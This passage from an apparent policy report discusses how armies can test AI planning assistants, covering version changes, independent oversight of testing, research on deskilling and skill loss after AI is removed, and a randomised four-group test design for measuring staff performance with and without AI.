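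A trial that began in spring 2026 and let officers use any model on GenAI.mil would have been testing a different mix by autumn, because the platform added Grok and ChatGPT in between. The Pentagon's guidebook warns that such rapid change makes it hard to generalise from any one test, and the Pentagon's developmental test office calls fixed configurations "unrealistic" for AI.

An army doesn't have to start again with each version, because some results depend more on people than on the model:

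| Result | Does it apply to a new version? |
|---|---|
| **Scores of staffs without AI** | Yes, while training and scenarios stay similar |
| **How far graders agree** | Mostly, if the plans look similar |
| **Time needed to check a draft** | Partly, since drafts may get longer or clearer |
| **How often officers catch mistakes** | Partly, since people may check less as the AI improves |
| **The AI's error rate and typical omissions** | No |
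| **Scores of staffs with AI** | No |

A new version of an AI adviser can be better on average and still cause new problems. Suppose the old version answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 90, but five of the new version's ten mistakes are about fuel, which the old version always got right. Officers who learned to trust the old version's fuel figures may not catch these mistakes. Testers should therefore compare which questions each version gets wrong, as well as the total scores.

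Testers could retest each new version in up to three stages. They would first run it alone on a withheld set of orders, which might take a day. If its mistakes had changed, they would give a few dozen officers drafts with known errors and count how many of the errors the officers caught. They would repeat the full trial with staffs only after a larger change, for example if an assistant that used to summarise orders began to recommend courses of action. The manual already requires programme managers to decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger a new test.

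The first stage can't replace the others. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations. The recruiters who did worse with better AI are an example. Comparing new AI-assisted staffs with an old control group is also risky, because students, instructors and graders change. Graders could partly correct for this by re-marking some old plans mixed in with the new ones.

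A headquarters could keep using the version it has tested until a new one has passed the first two stages, though the 30-day rule makes this harder. The headquarters would go without some improvements for a few weeks or months, but its officers would know the assistant's weaknesses.

### Who should run the test?

Suppliers know their products best and can test them cheaply, but they gain from a good result and can keep a bad one private. The government programme office also has an interest in the result, because a poor one delays its schedule. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, write that programme offices and contractors sometimes save money or time by accepting a higher risk of failure in operations. The incentive they describe is real, although both men used to direct the Pentagon's independent test office and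 so have a stake in defending it.

The best arrangement would have an independent tester write the scenarios, assign the staffs, appoint the graders and analyse the results, while the supplier installed the assistant and trained its users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly urges the Pentagon to go beyond supplier-led tests and to develop measures for teams of people and AI.

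In the United States, the natural candidate for this role is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), but it has lost most of its staff. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, and it oversees operational tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the government conducts these tests, while contractors may take part in developmental ones. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law didn't require. Its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the changes would save $300 million a year and speed up the delivery of weapons.

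GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. But the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had been cancelled or merged. It covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new technology, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's own *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists software and data expertise among the things needed to measure AI's performance and risks. A large trial of planning staffs would strain an office of this size, but it could still set the standards and approve the design while the services' own test agencies or staff colleges ran the trial.

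Public access to test results has also worsened. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). POGO, a watchdog group, found that direct links to the reports still worked on 17 August and republished the reports. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that by the end of August readers needed a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from such reports.

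This is a legitimate concern for planning staffs too. An enemy would benefit from knowing that a particular assistant tends to overlook soft riverbanks. But it would learn little from the number of staffs in a trial, the way researchers chose the control group, or the average gain and its margin of error. An army could publish those details and keep the scenarios, the plans and the list of typical mistakes secret. It should also register the trial publicly beforehand, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared.

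## What happens when a staff loses its AI?

None of the military trials described so far produced a denied score, because no staff that had grown used to an assistant then had to plan a mission without it. The closest case is the ICCES test, in which one group went back to planning by hand after only a day with the software. The evidence on losing AI therefore comes from people taking over when automation fails, students and professionals learning with AI, and doctors who used it and then worked without it. The results conflict, partly because losing an assistant can hurt a staff in several ways.

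### Disruption, missing understanding and lost skill

Suppose the brigade at the river loses its assistant at 14:00 on Monday, eight hours before its order is due. The first effect is disruption, because the task list, the fuel tables and half the draft order are on a server that nobody can reach. The officers don't know whether the outage will last ten minutes or two days, so they have to decide whether to use some of those eight hours to wait. Then they have to find another copy of the division's order and share out the work that the software was doing. Even a highly skilled staff would lose time this way. But the disruption ends once the staff is used to working by hand, and saved copies and a rehearsed drill would shorten it.

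Officers who don't understand the reasons for a plan can make mistakes later, when they carry it out. Suppose the assistant fails on Tuesday night instead, when the battalion is already at the ford. The synchronisation matrix shows the fuel trucks waiting on the near bank until dawn. An officer who worked out that timing would remember that the bank is too soft for trucks until the engineers have laid their matting. One who accepted it from an AI draft might see idle trucks and send them forward. The matrix records what the staff decided, but not which options it rejected or why. While the assistant works, the officer can at least ask it for the reason, although a language model may give a plausible one that had nothing to do with the draft.

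Skill loss builds up over months, before any outage. Officers who stop calculating march times become slower and less accurate at it, and those who join after the assistant arrives may never learn. Fan (2026) explains this in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* with the established finding that recalling facts, monitoring one's own work and correcting mistakes feel like obstacles but are part of how people learn. When an assistant does this work, officers lose the practice. Unlike disruption, the loss of skill still affects the staff a week later, when it starts a new plan knowing that it will have no AI.

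The timing of an outage determines which losses a staff suffers. Suppose staffs that never had AI score 60, while staffs accustomed to AI score 42 if they lose it halfway through a plan and 52 on a new plan a week later. Lost skill would then account for about eight points in both cases. The other ten points lost mid-plan would come from disruption and from not fully understanding a half-built plan. A headquarters that cut posts when it adopted AI would lose more points in both cases, because it would have too few people to do the work by hand, even if they were skilled.

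### How could a headquarters lose its assistant?

When a brigade uses a model in the cloud, each request travels by radio or satellite to a distant data centre, and the answer travels back. An enemy can jam the signal, attack the network or bomb the data centre, as Iran tried to do in the Gulf. The headquarters may also cut the link itself because its transmissions help the enemy find it or because it has to pack up its antennas and move.

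AI tools can fail without enemy action. The Irish central bank's tools failed for up to three hours at a time during an ordinary working week, and a content filter cut off one model's mission analysis briefs in mid-sentence. A supplier could also withdraw a model for commercial, legal or political reasons. The staff might get weeks of notice, which would give them time to save files and reassign work, but the outage could last much longer than jamming and so reveal more of the skill they had lost.

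Exercises may give a misleading impression of these risks. The 101st Airborne captains wrote for the Modern War Institute that their tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified training environment", so their results don't show how the brigade would have coped with an outage. They compare a headquarters' reliance on a commercial service for writing orders to its reliance on water or fuel. They want models that run on the Army's own equipment, close to the fighting. Those models wouldn't need a long-distance link and would be harder for a supplier to switch off, but the headquarters would still need power and working computers.

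Outages in war are also unlikely to be random. An enemy who knows that a staff relies on its AI assistant has most reason to jam the assistant when the staff urgently needs to change its plan. A tool that is available 95% of the time in peacetime could therefore be unavailable for most of the hours when the staff most needs it.

### What happens at the moment of removal?

Researchers have long studied how people take over from failed automation, often in simulated control rooms and cockpits. Participants use a system that works well until it fails, then do the task by hand. In a navigation task, for example, people who had used an expert system decided more slowly after it failed, and the delays were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation.

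In general, the more of a task automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it stops. Nine experiments compared different degrees of automation and then shut it down completely. In five, people did worse after the shutdown if the automation had been doing more of the task. Three found no such effect. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered less well when they had no part in carrying out the task.

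The kind of help seems to matter as well as the amount. The harm was greatest when automation chose what to do as well as gathering and analysing information, although very few experiments measured how well people took over in such cases. If the same is true of planning, a staff should cope better with losing software that lists the limits in the division's order than with losing software that recommends the ford. With the first kind, officers compare the crossings themselves, so they still know the options if the software fails.

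Most participants in these experiments were students, and many tasks required a response within seconds. A planning staff usually has hours to recover, so the disruption should do less harm. But a staff that doesn't fully understand its plan could struggle more than the participants did, because a brigade's plan contains far more reasoning to reconstruct than a control-room display does.

Language models can produce a similar drop after only a few minutes of use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 Americans online to solve 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer with a single word. They then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The people who lost it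 solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

However, the way the researchers screened participants exaggerated this gap. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, since weak participants could copy the AI's answers. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. Among the 585 who remained, the gap was six percentage points instead of 17, with 71% for people who had been given AI and 77% for those who had not (95% confidence interval roughly one to 12 points). The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

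People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so faded skill doesn't explain this result. The control group had practised on the earlier problems while many others had copied answers, and people who have just received instant answers may also be less willing to struggle. A staff that loses its assistant halfway through a plan could be both short of practice and less willing to persist. But participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, while officers have much stronger reasons to keep trying because their soldiers will carry out the plan.

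Liu and colleagues also found that the drop was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This gap doesn't show that asking for hints protects people, because those who choose to avoid AI, or to ask it only for hints, probably differ from those who ask for answers, even though all the groups had similar scores on the first test. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, and AI use can't explain that difference because neither group had help.

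In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This comparison has the same problem, since some participants may have asked for help because they were slower to begin with.

### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

An experiment in a Turkish high school came close to measuring all three of the scores an army needs. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors built on GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed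 hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. The table uses the differences Fan reports and sets the scores of students who practised without AI at 100.

| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Practised without AI** | 100 | 100 |
| **Practised with the ordinary chatbot** | 148 | 83 |
| **Practised with the hint-giving tutor** | 227 | no detectable difference from 100 |

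Students who used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse afterwards without it. A school that looked only at the practice problems would have missed the drop, and a staff college could make the same mistake by grading only exercises that students complete with an assistant. It is encouraging that students who used the hint-giving tutor did even better in practice and showed no measurable loss afterwards.

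These students were learning new material, much like captains on a course, so the experiment bears more on officers failing to acquire skills than on experienced staffs losing them. Instructors could write hints for a training exercise because they know what a good mission analysis should contain, but nobody can write them in advance for a real crisis. An army could therefore give students an assistant that asks questions and headquarters one that drafts answers.

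Adults have shown similar losses. Fan describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers used an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In an experiment by Barcaui, 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower.

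But using AI can also leave people better at working without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 American undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes studying a technical topic and writing an essay on it, with or without access to AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the gap had narrowed to 53.9% against 50.0%. The students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it that week.

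Students with access to AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. This may be why they learned more than the Turkish students did. Facts about carbon capture are also easier to learn from an explanation than how to solve equations, which takes practice. Planning requires both kinds of learning. An assistant could teach a new officer what a synchronisation matrix is for without making her any better at building one.

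Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write their essay lost their advantage once they had to write without it. That fits the idea that people learn from doing the work themselves. But these students were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to use AI that way.

Lawyers' work is closer to a staff's. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment in which law students who used AI to synthesise legal materials did that task 50 to 70% better than students without it. All the students then wrote a legal analysis without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. A staff would be in a similar position if it used AI for mission analysis and lost it before developing courses of action. The researchers suggest that AI had given the students a stronger foundation for the later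 work. If so, the result is good evidence that using AI did not reduce their understanding, but weaker evidence about their skill, because a student can write a better analysis from better notes without being more skilled.

Experience may also affect who benefits. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Seniors may recognise what is good in a draft and remember it, while juniors may simply accept it. If the same is true on a planning staff, junior officers would gain less than senior ones from reading the AI's work, even though they have more to learn.

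Fan concludes from the wider research that AI's effects on unaided ability range from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. The results consistently fit the idea that the effect depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but Fan does not consider this established yet, because no experiment has randomly assigned people to think more or less. Researchers can assign a tool that withholds answers, as Bastani and colleagues did, but they can't stop one student from copying its hints or make another student check its solutions.

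### Do experienced people lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence that experts can get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

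Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. Once the centres had the software, they used it only on randomly chosen days. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Most individual doctors' rates fell too.

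The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the fall may have had another cause. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the difference. Other changes in the patients, or in the clinics over that winter, could still have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises these possibilities and finds direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

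If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively when it was off. A doctor who noticed this habit might correct it quickly. Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation, because they still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies in the study without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. If planning officers formed the same habit, working by hand every other week might not protect those who treat these weeks as an interruption.

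A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
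|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last columns could easily be chance, but the results don't rule out harm. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software while they had it, so they had little reason to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but their later results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about seven. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who practised without AI, so it is also unclear whether the less experienced doctors would have done better that way.

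Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did alone and without AI after training. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients (the denied score), compared with 30.3% for the others (the unaided score). They also appear to have spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from the software's frequent alerts to inspect more carefully, but the times were missing for more than a third of patients.

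The weakness is that only six doctors examined the 6,000 patients. Orzeszko and colleagues report a confidence interval of about three to eight points, but it treats the patients as independent. The formula for officers on the same staff applies here too. Even if the similarity between one doctor's results, ρ, were only 0.01, the formula would divide the sample size by about 11, leaving the equivalent of about 550 independent patients. The interval would then run from roughly −3 to 13 points. The true similarity is probably higher, since the experienced Norwegian doctors' rates before AI ranged from 12 to 37%. One naturally careful doctor among the three who trained with AI could account for the whole difference.

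Colonoscopy differs from planning, so it is hard to say whether a staff would lose more or less. A doctor repeats the same visual search hundreds of times a year and works largely alone. A brigade staff may plan only a few large operations a year, so its skills have more time to fade between them. Officers also change posts often enough that some will have learned the job entirely with AI. But a staff has a written procedure to follow, and colleagues can remind each other of forgotten steps.

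### Which planning skills should officers keep?

Officers and military teachers disagree about how much of this risk to accept. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposes that the US Army draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to share with them and which skills soldiers must be able to use unaided, then train and assess people accordingly. Most people on either side could accept this in principle, but they disagree about where the line should go.

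The argument at the war colleges is about basic intellectual skills. Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, wants teachers to ensure that AI doesn't replace students' own progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. Jim Lacey, replying in "All AI—All the Time", objects that the colleges aren't "grade school" and that their students can already read and write. Lacey is right that officers won't forget how to write, but literacy doesn't make someone a good planner. Many officers who arrive at a staff college have never planned for a force as large as a brigade, so they are beginners at planning on that scale, and the harm to the Turkish students is relevant to them.

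Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, apply a distinction from medicine between losing a skill (deskilling), never acquiring it (never-skilling), and learning it wrongly from AI (mis-skilling). An officer who learned wargaming from a model that favours the friendly side, as the agents at Leavenworth sometimes did, might still underestimate the enemy when planning by hand. He would be harder to spot than an officer who had learned nothing, because he would work quickly and confidently.

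The proposed remedies mostly involve practice. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends planning exercises with simulations and compulsory pauses in which officers examine how they reached their judgements. An article for the Modern War Institute argues that leaders need to master the "science of warfighting" so they can step in when AI crashes or makes mistakes. The 101st Airborne captains tell staffs to "assume connectivity will fail", rehearse planning without their tools and find out which ones still work with a poor connection. Nobody has yet shown how much rehearsal is enough, and it takes time from other training.

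The case is strongest for keeping the skills that officers also need to check the AI's work. Suppose an assistant's draft allows two hours for a 12-kilometre night march. An officer who knows that troops cover about four kilometres an hour at night will see that they need three hours. If she can no longer make that estimate, she may miss the error, so the staff is worse off even when the assistant is working. The same applies to recognising an unstated task in an order or asking what the enemy would do next. The captains' section chiefs needed this kind of knowledge to catch wrong travel times and invented control measures.

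Developing and comparing courses of action by hand also seems worth preserving. The takeover experiments suggest that people struggle most after a failure if automation had been making their choices. A staff that built its own options will also understand the plan better when it has to make changes. The captains' brigade already works this way, although not to prepare for an outage.

Formatting is much easier to give up. Without its assistant, the brigade staff could brief the battalion commanders over a map and hand out a single page with a sketch instead of typing a full order with annexes. It would matter little that night if an officer had forgotten how to lay out an annex, as long as somebody still remembered why the trucks had to wait.

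## How can performance without the AI be tested?

An army that draws a competence line, as Reid proposes, must also check whether its staffs still have the skills that the line assigns to humans. Switching off the assistant during an exercise isn't enough, because the fall in a staff's score combines the loss of the AI's help with the harm done by depending on it.

### Four groups of staffs

A better test varies two things separately: whether a staff trained with the AI planning assistant, and whether it has the assistant on the day. It could run like this:

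1. Every staff plans a mission without AI, which gives it a starting score.
2. Researchers pick half the staffs at random to train with the assistant for six months. The other half trains by hand for the same number of hours.
3. Every staff receives a new order. Within each half, researchers again pick at random which staffs may use the assistant.
4. Officers who don't know how a staff trained or planned grade the plans out of 100.

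Suppose the average scores are as follows:

| | Plans with AI | Plans without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with AI** | 72 (aided score) | 48 (denied score) |
| **Trained without AI** | 66 (new to the tool) | 60 (unaided score) |

The gain and the dependence cost are both 12 points here. Staffs that first get the assistant on the day of the test, after a short introduction, score 66, so half of the gain comes from having the software and half from learning to use it well. If an army trained its staffs to plan by hand and issued the assistant only in a crisis, they would score 66 with it and 60 without it, instead of 72 and 48, at least until daily use made them dependent too.

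The AI-trained staffs lose 24 points without the assistant, and only a comparison with the control group, which trained and planned by hand, shows that 12 of these come from dependence. Comparing the AI-trained staffs with their own starting scores would understate that loss. Suppose all the staffs averaged 52 at the start. Those that trained with AI now score 48 without it, a drop of only four points. But the staffs that trained by hand rose to 60 over the same six months, so the other eight points of the loss from dependence are improvement that the AI-trained staffs missed.

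Leaving out any of the four groups leads to a different mistake:

| Missing score | What the army would see | Likely wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided (60)** | A fall from 72 to 48 | Dependence costs 24 points |
| **Denied (48)** | 72 with AI, 60 without | AI adds 12 points at no cost |
| **Aided (72)** | 48 after AI training, 60 after manual training | Training with AI only does harm |
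| **New to the tool (66)** | 72 with AI, 60 without | Any staff handed the assistant would gain 12 points |

If each staff plans one mission with AI and one without, the two missions must be equally hard, but neither may give away the answer to the other. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, solved this problem for the board games Connect Four and Othello. After a puzzle with AI help, participants played new positions that called for similar reasoning but had a different best first move, so remembering the AI's answer didn't help. For military planning, the river crossing might be paired with a port whose nearest berth is too shallow for supply ships. In both missions, the tempting option fails because supplies can't follow the troops. Unlike an endgame puzzle, a military mission has no best move that a computer can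 calculate, so researchers would need to try out both missions on other staffs first.

The control group should also lose whatever else the outage takes away. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people without AI had a sidebar showing worked solutions they had already seen. It disappeared when the other group lost its assistant, so a sudden change on the screen can't explain why the AI group did worse. Jamming could cut off a staff's shared digital map along with its AI. Suppose staffs trained by hand scored 60 with the map and would score 54 without it, while AI-trained staffs scored 48 without the map or the AI. Dependence on AI would then account for six points of the 12-point gap, and losing the map for the other six.

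Liu and colleagues' experiments are the closest published model for this kind of test. In their third experiment, with 168 people, the effect also appeared in reading comprehension, a task more like mission analysis. Those who had just lost AI help got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. But the whole session took about 13 minutes, and the test came immediately after the AI was removed, so the experiment can't show how six months of use would affect a staff or whether the effect would last until the next day.

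### How should the AI be taken away?

The denied score also depends on how the researchers remove the assistant. The 48 in the example is the score for staffs that learn, when they receive a new order, that they will have no AI. Removing the assistant at that point mostly tests their planning skill.

Removing the assistant midway through planning also tests how the staff handles disruption and how much it understands, but the result is harder to interpret. Lost time could push the staff's score below 48, while a good AI-written task list already on paper could push it above. Researchers should remove the assistant at the same point for every staff, for example just after the mission analysis briefing, and record which files the officers can still open. Testing some staffs each way would show how much of the loss saved copies and a rehearsed drill might prevent.

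#### With or without warning

If officers know the date of a test, they can print their files and practise manual methods the week before, and the score will partly measure that preparation. If they don't know an outage is possible, the test is unrealistically harsh, since any staff in a war should expect jamming. A reasonable compromise is to tell every staff that the assistant will fail in some exercises, but not which ones.

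The results of a test also depend on how the staff learns of the failure. *Training for Operations in a Contested Space Domain* (Dupre, Paschal and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US Army's large staff exercises mostly simulated the loss of satellite services with "white cards", messages from the people running the exercise. These messages can alert players to a problem they would have to notice themselves in a war. Telling the staff by card that its AI is down is enough to test manual planning, but not to test whether officers would realise that the AI was working from old data.

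#### Total or partial loss

Major Spencer Waters writes in *Training in the DDIL Environment* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2022) that real jamming is "incremental, intermittent" and degrades equipment only temporarily. Flight simulators represent this so badly that training officers often just switch GPS off, which he considers incomplete training. An AI assistant can also fail partially. The connection might drop every few minutes, its data on unit locations might be six hours old, or the headquarters might have to use a smaller, less accurate model on a local computer.

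A partial failure could do more harm than a total one. When the assistant stops working completely, the brigade's officers know they have to plan by hand. If it keeps writing fluent answers from that morning's reports, they may send a battalion to the ford without knowing that the enemy's reserve has moved there. A staff with stale data could therefore score below the 48 it gets with no assistant. Officers who switch to a smaller local model may check its work only as much as they checked the better model's, which may not be enough.

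The US Army already has equipment that might help stage partial failures. During the Ivy Mass exercise in Colorado in April and May 2026, engineers used an emulator to simulate denied, degraded and intermittent connections on the 4th Infantry Division's new command network, according to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*. If the emulator can target a single service, researchers could slow or cut the link to the assistant without affecting the rest of the network.

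#### Weeks or years of use

A test after a few weeks of using the AI mostly measures habits, but after several years some of the officers tested would never have planned a mission by hand. The loss in performance from dependence could grow or shrink over that time, so the army would have to repeat the test, perhaps once a year.

A control group requires some staffs to keep training without AI for years, which few commanders would accept if the assistant is useful. An army that hasn't yet issued an assistant could instead introduce it gradually and choose at random which headquarters get it first. The headquarters still waiting for it would serve as the control group.

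#### With or without rehearsal

Suppose some of the AI-trained staffs also spend one day a month planning without the assistant, and they score 57 when they lose it. Dependence then lowers their score by three points instead of 12, so rehearsal has removed three quarters of the loss. An army that measured only how far each staff's score fell when it lost the assistant would see much less benefit. If both groups score 72 with the assistant, the fall shrinks from 24 points to 15, so rehearsal seems to have removed little more than a third of it. If the army tested only staffs that didn't rehearse, it might conclude that using AI unavoidably lowers unaided scores by 12 points.

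Researchers should randomly choose which staffs rehearse without AI, because commanders who volunteer for extra manual practice probably run better staffs anyway. The other AI-trained staffs should spend the same day each month practising with the assistant, so that both groups get the same amount of training. The rehearsing staffs should also plan a mission with AI, to check whether manual practice has made them worse at using the assistant. A small trial could distinguish a score of 57 from 48, but not from 60, so it couldn't show whether any dependence remains after rehearsal. That would take about 180 staffs per group if the standard deviation is 10 points.

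### What should observers measure?

Graders should base the denied score on whatever the staff has ready at the deadline, even if it is only a sketch and a page of notes. The score summarises how good the plan is, but two staffs that both score 48 points may need different remedies. One might have produced a sound plan too late for the battalions to use, while the other finished on time but made many mistakes. Three further measures would help tell such cases apart.

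#### Time to resume useful work

Researchers should start timing when the assistant fails and stop when the staff finishes a product that the battalions can act on. They need to choose this product beforehand, or each staff will claim to have resumed work as soon as it starts writing. A warning order would be a good choice. The captains from the 101st Airborne wrote for the Modern War Institute that their staff, using AI, sent one within an hour of receiving the division's order.

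Testers should split the total time into the time staff spend noticing the failure, waiting or trying to fix it, and working by hand. Noticing can take a long time. In the U.S. Army's *'Space kits' help Soldiers recognize jamming on comms devices, networks*, Captain Zeke Clayson, who oversaw space training at the Army's combat training centres, says units "immediately assume it's an equipment issue or an operator issue" when somebody jams their GPS. He has seen this degrade a whole brigade's operations.

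Suppose a brigade's AI assistant fails at 14:00. The officers notice at once, try to reconnect until 14:50 and finish a usable warning order at 16:30, two and a half hours after the failure. If staffs trained to work by hand need an hour to write the same order from scratch, the failure added 90 minutes, of which 50 were spent trying to reconnect and 40 were lost to slower work. A rule to stop trying after ten minutes would save most of the reconnection time, but only practice would make the officers faster at writing the order by hand.

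Some staffs may not recover before the exercise ends. Leaving them out would make the average recovery time look shorter than it is, so researchers should report how many did not recover and use the median time for all staffs, including those.

#### Errors in the first order after the loss

The first order matters most because the battalions start moving on it, and a correction may reach them too late. Observers could begin their checklist with the mistakes that the captains found in AI drafts at Fort Polk, such as wrong unit names. But tired officers working by hand make other mistakes. They may copy an old task or leave one out. The checklist should cover both kinds and count omissions, because otherwise a staff could score well by issuing a very short order.

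Errors also differ in importance. A misspelt village name may do no harm, while a reversed pair of phase lines could send one battalion into another's fire. Graders could separately count the errors that would change what a battalion does. If the assistant fails partway through planning, they should note which errors were already in the AI's draft, since those show poor checking rather than poor manual planning.

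#### Explaining and amending the plan

To measure how well officers understand a plan the assistant drafted, observers could turn the assistant off after the staff has adopted the plan, then question each officer separately, without notes. They could ask why the fuel trucks wait on the near bank, which option the staff rejected, and what would make that option better than the current one.

Next, observers would change one fact. Scouts might report that the enemy's reserve has moved to the ford, and the staff would have 30 minutes to amend the plan. The graders would check whether the amended plan still works, for example whether the battalion has enough fuel for a longer route. Amending the plan is harder than answering the questions, because an officer may remember a reason from the briefing without being able to use it.

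People find it harder to amend a plan that somebody else wrote, so a staff that trained without AI and amends its own plan is only a partial comparison. Researchers should also have some of these staffs amend a plan written by another human staff. If they struggle as much as staffs amending an AI-written plan, the difficulty comes from amending someone else's plan, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

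It would also help to record how staffs use the assistant during the months of training. In Li and colleagues' games, people who explained their own reasoning to the AI tended to do better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), and those who only asked it for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). Better players may be more inclined to explain their reasoning, so this doesn't prove that the habit protects anyone. But if the same pattern appeared among staffs, a commander could use the records to identify those at risk before an outage.

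### What can armies copy from jamming exercises?

Armies have long practised working without satellite navigation and radio links, and they can build on that training to test staffs without the AI. Dupre and colleagues describe a US Army training sequence called "crawl, walk, run", in which soldiers get eight hours of instruction, then see jamming demonstrated on a range, and finally face it in a field exercise.

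*Armor in a Space-Contested Environment* (Beemer, 2025) describes a similar sequence in one brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division. In December 2024, the brigade's senior staff officers had a 90-minute class on the threat. In January, trainers jammed GPS while companies practised a night attack on an obstacle, but each run was too short for the company leaders to notice the jamming. The trainers then began showing leaders its effects before each run. That spring the brigade went to the National Training Center in California, where the opposing force produced 108 hours of interference over ten days and affected every main command post.

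The brigade kept switching between means of communication, reported the interference and helped to destroy several jammers. About halfway through an exercise, the senior trainers usually consider whether jamming is stopping a unit from meeting its other training goals. This time their commander asked for new ways to challenge the brigade. Beemer rates the brigade's communications among the best of the last several years.

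This is encouraging but weak evidence of how much rehearsal helps. Beemer was one of the instructors, and the brigade had been to the same centre ten months earlier. The brigade was not compared with a similar one that went through without the preparation. Nobody scored its plans, because the aim was to keep the brigade communicating.

Experience of jamming alone doesn't seem to be enough. Beemer reports that the final reviews of all nine brigades that visited the centre in 2024 made almost the same recommendations as a 2018 Army handbook, and that even units returning a year later often repeated their mistakes. In Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), Captain Jake Thomas still sees "an over-reliance on technology" there. An annual test of planning without AI could have equally little effect unless staffs practise between tests.

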